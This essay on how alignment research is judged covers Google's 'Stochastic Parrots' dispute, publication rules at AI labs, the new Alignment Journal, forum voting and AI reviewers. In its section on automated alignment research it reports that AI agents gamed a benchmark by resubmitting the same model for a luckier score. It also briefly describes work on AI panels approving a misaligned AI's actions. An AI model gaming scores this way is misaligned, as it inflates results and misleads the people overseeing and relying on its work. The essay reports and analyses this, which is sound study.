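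A researcher whose laboratory rejects her work can try another company, which gives her something like the second chance in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures Nolan obtained from the data company Zeki. The second chance helps her less if all the companies want the same kind of work.

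### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The dispute over publication at Google in 2020 is the best documented, because emails from both sides leaked. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, had written a paper with four Google colleagues and two outside researchers, including Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. The paper reviewed the risks of large language models and reported no new experiments. The authors warned about the environmental impact of training the models and about collections of text too large for anyone to check for bias. They also thought that work on the models drew effort away from other research, and that the models' fluent text could fool readers. Google had a commercial interest in the subject, since its search engine relied on one of its language models.

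In a talk about the paper *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) says that it cleared Google's approval process before the authors submitted it in October to FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They also sent it to more than 30 people for comment. In late November, Google told Gebru, a co-author, to retract the paper or remove its Google authors' names.

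In an email to colleagues, published in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, Gebru described how Google ordered her to retract a paper. She had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and in two months had heard nothing from them except requests for updates. Then her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract it within days. She asked what was wrong and whether she could change it. Eventually she learned that her manager could read her some feedback from a confidential document, but she wasn't allowed to know who had written it. She answered the feedback in writing, and Google repeated the order.

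Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff in an email that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the deadline, although Google requires two weeks, and that somebody had approved it without waiting for the reviewers. He said a team from several departments then decided that the paper ignored too much relevant research. For example, it discussed the environmental impact of large models but not later work that made them much more efficient, and bias but not recent methods for reducing it. According to Dean, Gebru said she would leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone he had consulted, and Google accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her.

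An honest referee might raise the same objections to the paper that Dean did. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) is based on a draft with 128 references. The draft mentioned several attempts to shrink language models and measure their bias, but argued that these were not enough. So Dean and the authors may have disagreed partly about how much credit recent improvements deserved. Gebru also demanded the reviewers' names, which most journals would not disclose because their referees are usually anonymous.

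Missing references are normally a reason to ask for a revision. Bender told MIT Technology Review that she was open to adding more, and the conference didn't need the final version until 22 January, about eight weeks after Google's order. Google's alternative, taking its employees' names off the paper, would not improve the literature review, though it would protect Google's reputation, whether from weak scholarship or from an embarrassing argument. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that internal reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

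Google has made its own interests a more explicit part of how it reviews its researchers' work. Dave and Dastin's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (Reuters, 2020) describes an extra round of review, which three employees said began that June, on top of the usual check for trade secrets. The sensitive topics included bias in Google's services, the oil industry, China and systems that recommend content. A senior manager told researchers who had written a study on recommendations to "take great care to strike a positive tone", according to correspondence read to the reporters.

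The conference accepted the paper on 22 December. Its reviewers had finished their main reviews before the dispute reached the press, so the publicity could have influenced the final decision but not those reviews. Gebru was a co-founder of the conference, and her co-author Margaret Mitchell was one of its programme chairs, as VentureBeat reported. Conferences normally keep organisers away from decisions on their own papers, but the acceptance is still weaker evidence of merit than if the authors had held no posts there.

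The opposite verdicts don't by themselves prove that Google's reviewers acted in bad faith. At NeurIPS, two committees with the same instructions disagreed on about a quarter of papers. The conference and Google were also answering different questions, since the conference had to decide whether the paper was worth presenting and Google had to decide whether it wanted its name on it. An employer can have legitimate reasons to reject a good paper. But Dean publicly gave only procedural and scientific reasons, and an author who hears only those can't tell whether better scholarship would have changed the decision.

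*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) came out in March 2021. Google still didn't let its employees appear as authors, and Margaret Mitchell, whom it had fired in February, was listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google's research executives later promised a questionnaire to help scientists through the review and said that most papers would need no extra vetting, according to ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*. The dispute made the paper famous, and Bender assumed that most of her audience had heard of it from the news, but outsiders never learn of a dispute when authors quietly withdraw their paper.

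### Publication rules since 2025

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research, which does not contradict the scientists' account.

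Withholding unfavourable results matters more for safety than delaying publication of a commercially useful method. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Suppose a company's researchers run ten studies of a model and four find a serious weakness. If the company blocks three of those four, outsiders will see a weakness in one study out of seven instead of four out of ten, even if every published paper is correct.

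Meta also tightened its rules in 2025. Huang and Weinberg, in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*, reported that FAIR's papers would need additional review. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered stepping down that September, partly because the company had appointed another chief scientist, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. heise online's *FAIR* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that the company had "not prevented researchers from publishing". But additional review can still make publication slower and more tiresome, and researchers may stop proposing papers that they expect to have trouble with.

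*Wired* reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative economic findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. This reportedly led two or more members of staff to leave. One was the economist Tom Cunningham, whose farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the economic research team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). All three articles repeat the *Wired* report, so they don't confirm it independently.

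Anthropic publishes a good deal of safety research, including results that reflect badly on its own models. When it announced its August 2026 study of automated alignment research, it disclosed that its model had tried to cheat. It didn't say who in the company had to approve the study or whether anyone had asked for changes.

### Why OpenAI pays for research elsewhere

OpenAI has argued that research inside laboratories is not enough. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it announced $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) for the Alignment Project, the British government's grant programme. This is about a fifth of the programme's fund of more than £27 million.

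OpenAI thinks companies like itself are best placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. But it says they have no such advantage in many other kinds of research, and that independent teams should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans. It also wants people working on other approaches in case today's main methods stop working as AI advances. Its call for "uncorrelated work" is close to Kitcher's argument for dividing scientists among rival approaches.

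A company has good reason to let somebody else choose the outside projects it funds. Projects picked by OpenAI's managers would probably share some of the assumptions behind its internal ones. OpenAI says that its money doesn't influence the selection, and only increases the number of already vetted projects that the programme can fund. The grant therefore helps proposals that expert reviewers liked and the programme couldn't otherwise afford, but not unusual ones that never reached the shortlist.

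The announcement is also good publicity, and the $7.5 million doesn't show how OpenAI weighs conceptual research against its own needs. One would have to know how much compute and staff time OpenAI gives to such research internally to judge that.

### Letting a score decide

For some safety research, a laboratory can avoid much of this argument by testing the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested methods for training AI models out of ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed most of the methods. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults and had up to eight hours for each idea.

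Each method got about half an hour to train a small model on one processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks for the fault. The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (trained score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model was honest 40% of the time before training and 85% afterwards, the method closed 45 of the 60 percentage points between the model's starting score and 100%, or 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the shares from each benchmark with a geometric mean, which drops sharply if a method does badly on any one of them. Shares of 75%, 75% and 5% have an ordinary average of 52% but a geometric mean of only 30%, and a single share of zero makes the score zero. They also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics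 or following instructions.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six researchers' methods averaged 20%. That comparison favors the agents because it sets their best methods against the average human one. Anthropic says Claude's best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

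Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven in other ways. The humans got one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents learned from each result and reported the best of roughly 150 methods. With that many noisy scores, the highest will partly reflect luck. In 26 of the 39 methods that the researchers classed as cheating, the agents resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

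The study is more useful as an example of how to judge research without a committee. Chen and colleagues built all 30 human ideas and trained a model with each one three times, whereas a panel would have had to guess which ideas would work. At half an hour each, the 90 runs come to about 45 hours on a single processor. When testing takes so little computing time, a funder hardly needs to review proposals in advance. The score also doesn't depend on the author's reputation, so an unknown researcher with a good method should do as well as a professor.

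Testing can also settle some arguments about taste. Chen and colleagues gave the agents a human idea to start from in 30 further runs, which did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. In two other runs, they accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. In a separate audit, the winning novel method did much better than the ordinary one against power seeking but worse against sycophancy, so a committee that generally favored or opposed novelty would have chosen the worse method for one of the two problems.

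But scores alone don't encourage variety. Without the novelty requirement, 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy used the same basic published technique. If that technique stops working on more capable models, nobody judged on scores alone will have had a reason to develop an alternative.

People also still had to choose the faults, the benchmarks and the abilities that a method mustn't damage. These choices mattered because methods that the agents had optimised on just one benchmark didn't work well more generally. In the first version, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, although people had picked the benchmarks and AI models graded some of the answers. The later version has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and in it they wrote more cautiously that benchmarks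 fixed in advance replace open-ended human judgement.

Some faults have no benchmark because they are too new or too rare. Others may appear only after an AI system has been working for days, so a half-hour experiment would miss them and a longer one would cost far more. In principle, someone could still eventually build a test for either kind of fault.

Kosoy's programme is harder to measure. The formula needs an original score and a perfect score, and a theorem about agents facing irreversible choices has neither. Her group could count theorems or train a small model on a problem with two doors, but neither would show whether the theory will apply to the AI systems that companies eventually build. A benchmark also can't reveal the hidden errors that Bowkis and colleagues fear if those errors are in the reasoning that led people to trust the benchmark. A manager who allocated compute only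 by measured improvement would therefore give none to work like Kosoy's, even though no one had judged it to be bad.

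## A specialist journal, forum review and AI reviewers

Machine learning conferences have little reason to accept a theory like Kosoy's, and neither do managers who go by benchmark scores. In 2026 a new journal set out to review such work, and Kosoy became one of its eight senior editors. By then alignment researchers had been reviewing one another's work on public forums for years, and some conferences had begun using AI models as reviewers.

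### Work that other venues handle badly

Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, who are starting the Alignment Journal, think every existing venue handles alignment research badly in some way. Machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in AI capabilities, and their reviewers are rushed and weakly motivated. Traditional journals are slow and often don't know the alignment literature. Workshops attract good papers but filter them poorly and do little for an author's career. Forums publish instantly, but MacKinlay and Riedel believe often only the most popular posts get deep expert review.

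This diagnosis comes from people with a journal to promote, but their complaint about conferences is plausible, and only partly about bad judgement. A reviewer who applies a conference's standards correctly may still reject a paper on agent foundations because the conference has a different purpose.

The Alignment Journal's editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". They will decline benchmark papers without sending them to reviewers, and will do the same with interpretability papers that only report what somebody found inside a model. They would probably also decline a paper on one of the training methods that Anthropic's agents discovered if its only merit were a good score.

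Accepted papers must be correct, add insight and be valuable. To count as valuable, a paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. That is a high standard, but a paper can meet it with a very small audience. The journal doesn't require strict novelty.

It also invites negative results, including failed attempts to express an idea mathematically, if the author can explain the failure. Publishing such a failure would give a researcher with no employer something to show for two years of work.

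### Speculative philosophy

After *An alignment journal coming soon* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026) announced the project, a commenter asked whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy, including work that was not yet clear even to its author. He thought most of the key questions about alignment were philosophical, but admitted that reviewers would find such work especially hard to judge.

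The reply was sympathetic but wary. The journal could review a subject well only if it had a good editor for it, and seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new journal in a mathematical field. Separate sections for mathematics, experiments and philosophy might help, but would be hard to get right. But a journal that excluded the work that mattered would be pointless. Asked to suggest model papers, the commenter named Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, and some essays that he conceded probably couldn't go in a journal.

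The journal later announced a scope that includes moral philosophy and metaethics, and the philosopher Seth Lazar is a senior editor. But the editors will decline essays that set out an agenda or a position without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. A philosopher with a precise argument could therefore get published there, but probably not one who is still looking for the right concepts. The rule is reasonable for a journal, because referees can't certify a claim that no one has yet stated, but it means that people developing a new line of thought will have to look elsewhere for their first readers.

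### Paying reviewers and publishing what they think

The Alignment Journal expects to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. One proposed schedule is

pay = ($100 + $20 per page) × quality + $100 per week early + $300 for the summary

where quality is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, and the last term goes only to the reviewer who writes a public summary of the paper. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, delivered two weeks early by the reviewer who also writes the summary, would earn $1,500. MacKinlay and Riedel think that about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, since they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

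On that 20-page paper, excellence is worth $500 and finishing a week sooner only $100, so the schedule gives reviewers little reason to rush. But it doesn't count appendices, where mathematicians often put their proofs. A reviewer who spent a week checking a 40-page appendix would earn the same as one who skipped it, unless the editor noticed and rated the review excellent. The founders expect to have to adjust the payments for long appendices, and say they will change or scrap the payments if these have bad effects. Some reviewers, including most government researchers and some foreign students, can't accept the money but could direct it to a charity.

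The public summary may be the more useful experiment. In it, a reviewer explains what the paper adds, what its weaknesses are and who should read it, whereas readers ordinarily learn only that a journal accepted the paper.

The founders tried this on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference. One of the papers, Abram Demski's *Communication & Trust*, examines when an agent that follows updateless decision theory would not want to rewrite itself. The reviewer Daniel Herrmann thought its most significant contribution was perhaps a definition of a fair decision problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares had admitted they lacked. He warned that the formalism was dense, the theorems relied on strong assumptions and readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. He also pointed out that the framework was better suited to proving results about updateless theory than to comparing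 it with its rivals.

A funder in Habryka's position, impressed by a programme he can't fully follow, could learn a lot from a page like that, but he would have to allow for some politeness. Authors who dislike the summary can ask for changes and withdraw the paper if they don't get them, so both sides have a reason to settle on mild wording. The ODYSSEY summaries caused very little conflict, which might mean that they were fair or that they were gentle.

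Under the tentative plan, researchers whose paper is rejected may publish their exchange with the reviewers, who remain anonymous. This would let outsiders look for false rejections, although researchers who receive an embarrassing report will presumably not publish it.

### What the senior editors control

The senior editors of the Alignment Journal have authority over all its scholarly decisions, and they also approve and remove senior editors. A senior editor may handle a paper herself but will usually recruit an action editor to run the review under her supervision. The whole board hears appeals and other contentious matters, and for now it decides editorial policy by consensus. The journal also has an advisory board, which includes Paul Christiano and Marcus Hutter. An adviser can agree to act as an ombudsman and hear complaints about the editors.

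Unusual papers are likely to be contentious. If one reaches the full board, an enthusiastic editor can't accept it on her own, the way a regrantor can fund a project. She has to persuade seven colleagues to support it, or at least not to block it.

Editors may also hand out most of the prestige, because the founders have considered setting a modest bar for acceptance and giving awards to the best papers. They concede that this would shift influence to a process that is less transparent and harder to appeal. The process might also be more arbitrary. At NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees that chose papers for talks and spotlights picked only 3 of the same papers.

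With Kosoy's appointment, papers on learning theory and agency will have an editor who can understand them. But the best-qualified editor for such a paper may often know its author or work on the same agenda, and a critic of that agenda may need Kosoy's approval to be published. The journal's early plans did not settle the policy on conflicts of interest.

The organisation behind the PIBBSS fellowship is the journal's legal parent, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the journal supplementary funding. An author could train at PIBBSS, live on a grant from that fund and publish in a journal that both support. The funders don't choose the papers, but if the same small group supplies the mentors, recommenders and referees, a grantmaker who later counts the publication as a separate endorsement may be counting some people's opinions twice.

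MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could now submit to the journal. Its website then showed no published papers and four under review, which together had 3 of the 9 reviewers they needed. The founders had hoped to receive submissions from April at the earliest, and eventually to publish papers within about a month of receiving them. Nobody can yet say whether the journal is faster or fairer than a conference.

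### Features that help a stranger, and features that don't

The journal's design would help an unknown author working alone. The journal plans to charge no fees and to accept authors from anywhere. It publicly lists papers under review so that any researcher can volunteer to review one, and the editors then check the volunteer's expertise. A strange paper could thus reach the one person in another field who understands it. The editors also plan to use language models to search for reviewers who are not connected to the field through citations or colleagues. This seems a sensible job for an AI system because the editors can quickly dismiss a poor suggestion.

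Relying on volunteers introduces bias, since the people keenest to review a paper may be the author's friends or opponents. The founders reply that journals already let authors suggest reviewers, which is probably worse. Outsiders can also infer that a paper has failed if it disappears from the public list. This may matter more to a newcomer than to a professor with many other papers.

Other features favour insiders. Before October, the journal selected papers and invited their authors, though anyone could email to request an invitation. Reviewers see the authors' names. Authors must first post the paper under their names on an accepted academic preprint server, and LessWrong isn't on the list. arXiv, the best-known server, asks many first-time authors to find an established author who will endorse them.

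The founders think hiding authors' names is hopeless now that preprints are common and language models can guess who wrote a paper. They may be right about well-known authors. But among borderline papers at ICLR, authors from outside the top institutions were at a noticeable disadvantage only if they had already posted a preprint. The journal could let unknown authors submit before posting a preprint and see whether this makes a difference.

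The journal could also have become harder for outsiders to publish in. A commenter on the first announcement suggested discouraging worthless AI-written submissions by having authors stake enough money to pay the reviewers if the paper turned out to be junk. When one of the organisers worried about how research institutions would react, the commenter proposed asking only independent researchers for a stake. Another participant pointed to the physics journal *Quantum*, which waives its fees for anyone who asks. As far as he knew, it had not been overrun, because its editors turn bad papers away themselves.

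### Votes, comments and a second look

The AI Alignment Forum opened in October 2018 and replaced an older forum for agent foundations, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. Its founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal. They chose a forum because they thought those formats were out of date and that a forum could provide much faster and more comprehensive peer review. The new journal's founders are building theirs eight years after the forum opened.

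On LessWrong, which shares posts with the Alignment Forum, registered readers vote posts and comments up or down. Votes help decide how prominently a post appears, and a vote counts for more if the voter has earned more points from other people's votes. Comments appear under a name or a pseudonym, and anyone can answer them. Each winter, users nominate posts from the previous year, write reviews of them and vote on which were the most valuable.

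This system has advantages for researchers with no institution. They can publish immediately, without a fee, an endorsement or prior approval of a proposal, and a specialist may point out a mistake within hours. The thread under the journal's announcement was itself a useful review. Besides the exchange about philosophy, one reader said that phrases such as "credibly status-accruing" would make ordinary academics feel that the post was not for them, and he was promised plainer language.

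But nobody on a forum has a duty to read a post, whereas a journal editor who has accepted a paper for review must keep looking until she finds referees. A difficult post can disappear from view within days because its few competent readers were busy. The journal's founders think this happens to most posts, though they give no figures. To measure it properly, one could take a random sample of technical posts, including those with few votes, and count how many received a comment from someone who had checked the argument.

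A high score doesn't show that voters followed the argument, either. The post that opened the journal to submissions reached 89 points before anyone had commented on it. Readers evidently liked it, but a similar score on a mathematical proof would not show that any voter had followed it.

Reputation affects who gets a reply. MacAskill, a well-known philosopher, criticized functional decision theory, which had many supporters, and drew a long reply from a specialist who had already seen a draft. A stranger with an equally good criticism of an obscure theory couldn't count on such a reader. Voting also favors established users. A voter's weight comes from earlier approval by other users, so people whose writing the community already likes have the most influence. They may well be better judges on average, but they are poorly placed to catch mistakes the community shares.

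The yearly review partly corrects for fashion, because voters can see whether anybody used an idea after the initial excitement faded. It works less well for posts that few people noticed, since somebody has to remember a post to nominate it. It may also come too early for unusual work, since novel scientific papers tend to gain recognition more slowly.

### AI reviewers at real conferences

While planning its own tools, the Alignment Journal collected the results of several trials of AI reviewing. The largest was at AAAI-26, a general AI conference, where each of 22,977 submissions received one clearly labelled AI review. The reviews included no scores or recommendations. They cost less than $1 each, and the whole set took under a day.

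In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine aspects of quality. The AI was furthest ahead at finding technical errors, raising points nobody had considered and suggesting improvements to presentation. About 47% of reviewers said it had caught concerns that people would struggle to catch, and about 49% said it had missed things that people would catch. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of a paper. The AI's typical faults were nitpicking, long-windedness, occasional misreadings and weak judgement of novelty and significance.

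These are opinions about reviews, so they don't show how often the AI was right. But they suggest that the AI would be useful for checking a paper like MIRI's online-learning paper, which has a gap in its proofs, and of little use for deciding whether such a theorem matters for safety.

The medical journal *NEJM AI* tried GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as extra reviewers of clinical trials. The models found flaws in design and statistics that some human reviewers had missed. The editors used them only on manuscripts they already thought likely to be accepted, so the experiment could reveal false acceptances but not false rejections.

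In 2025, ICLR used an AI system to read more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and privately suggest improvements, for example when a comment was vague or the paper had already answered it. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, and people who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. This is good evidence that AI can make reviews clearer and more specific, but a reviewer can still give clear, specific reasons for rejecting an idea that deserves a chance.

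Allen-Zhu and Xu proposed in 2025 that authors and reviewers should try to convince an AI arbitrator instead of each other. They argue that writing a paper is harder than reviewing it, that reviewing it is harder than auditing the review, and that auditing the review is harder than following an argument in which both sides have stated their case. The first comparison is Leike's argument about evaluation, and the other two extend it.

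Complexity theory has a similar, precise result. A checker with limited time who can put random questions to an untrusted expert can verify any claim in a class that most theorists believe is much larger than NP, the class of claims the checker can verify by reading a written proof. But those claims have definite mathematical answers. If an author and a referee disagree about whether anyone will build AI that fits a theorem's assumptions, there may be no question whose answer would settle it for the arbitrator. Allen-Zhu and Xu's supporting experiments used one real ICLR rejection.

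The journal plans to start more modestly. AI would flag errors that an editor can check quickly, and reviewers would see an AI report only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't shape their first impressions. Later, the journal might automatically return flagged papers to their authors and invite them to fix the problems or explain that they had considered the criticism. This might help authors who have no colleagues to read their drafts, as long as the flags were usually right.

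### Agreement with people is a weak test

The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research in economics and policy, compared five language models with its human evaluators on 33 to 45 papers. In its very preliminary results, the strongest models' overall ratings matched human ratings about as well as human ratings matched one another. This result is rough, because with 40 papers a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.7.

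Even a precise version would leave the main question open, because a model can agree with reviewers by sharing their mistakes. Suppose that each human score is the sum of three unrelated parts:

score = quality + prejudice that all reviewers share + private opinion

If quality and the shared prejudice each have a variance of 1, and private opinion has a variance of 2, the correlations with one human reviewer's scores are as follows.

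| Judge | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Another human reviewer | 0.50 |
| A flawless judge of quality | 0.50 |
| A model that has learned only the prejudice | 0.50 |
| A model that has learned quality and prejudice | 0.71 |

In this example, a perfect judge agrees with people no better than a model that has no information about quality. A model that copies the reviewers, including their prejudice, agrees with people better than either, so a developer who chose the model with the highest agreement would choose the prejudiced one. This risk is plausible because scientists in the 2026 rating study preferred ideas close to their own hypotheses, and Spangher's models may have learned prejudices along with tacit judgement.

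A more informative test would change only something that ought not to matter. A tester could rewrite a sound paper in the vocabulary of a fashionable subfield, or remove the author's university, and see whether the model's verdict changed. To test how well the model judges novelty, she could submit a paper whose main idea repeats an obscure earlier one. Asking about the same paper several times would reveal an unstable verdict but could miss a prejudice, because a prejudiced model can give the same verdict every time. Old papers that later became famous, such as word2vec, are less useful because the model has probably read about their success.

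Adding models helps only if their faults differ. *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, a manuscript under review at the Alignment Journal, works out when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions even though none of the reviewers shares the goals of that AI's owner. Suppose the owner cares about speed plus safety, one reviewer cares only about speed and another only about safety. If both must approve, any action that passes improves speed or safety, or both, and harms neither. The guarantee fails if one objection isn't enough to stop an action, but adding a second reviewer of each kind restores it.

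The manuscript, which no referee had yet agreed to review, is about actions, but the same reasoning suggests a limit on AI panels that review research. If none of the models can judge a paper's significance, their unanimous approval doesn't show that the paper is significant.

### Agents' papers and human judges

AI systems have also begun to produce research that needs judging. *Mirror*, a journal of AI interpretability, publishes studies that language models carried out and wrote by themselves.

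In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from unpublished NeurIPS work to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

The original authors knew these questions better than almost any referee would, so their verdicts deserve more weight. But they had already chosen their own approach, which may have made them hard on a different one. Two papers are too few to show how much this mattered. Kirgis and colleagues could find out more by asking specialists who had never worked on these questions to judge the agents' papers alongside the originals, without knowing which were which.
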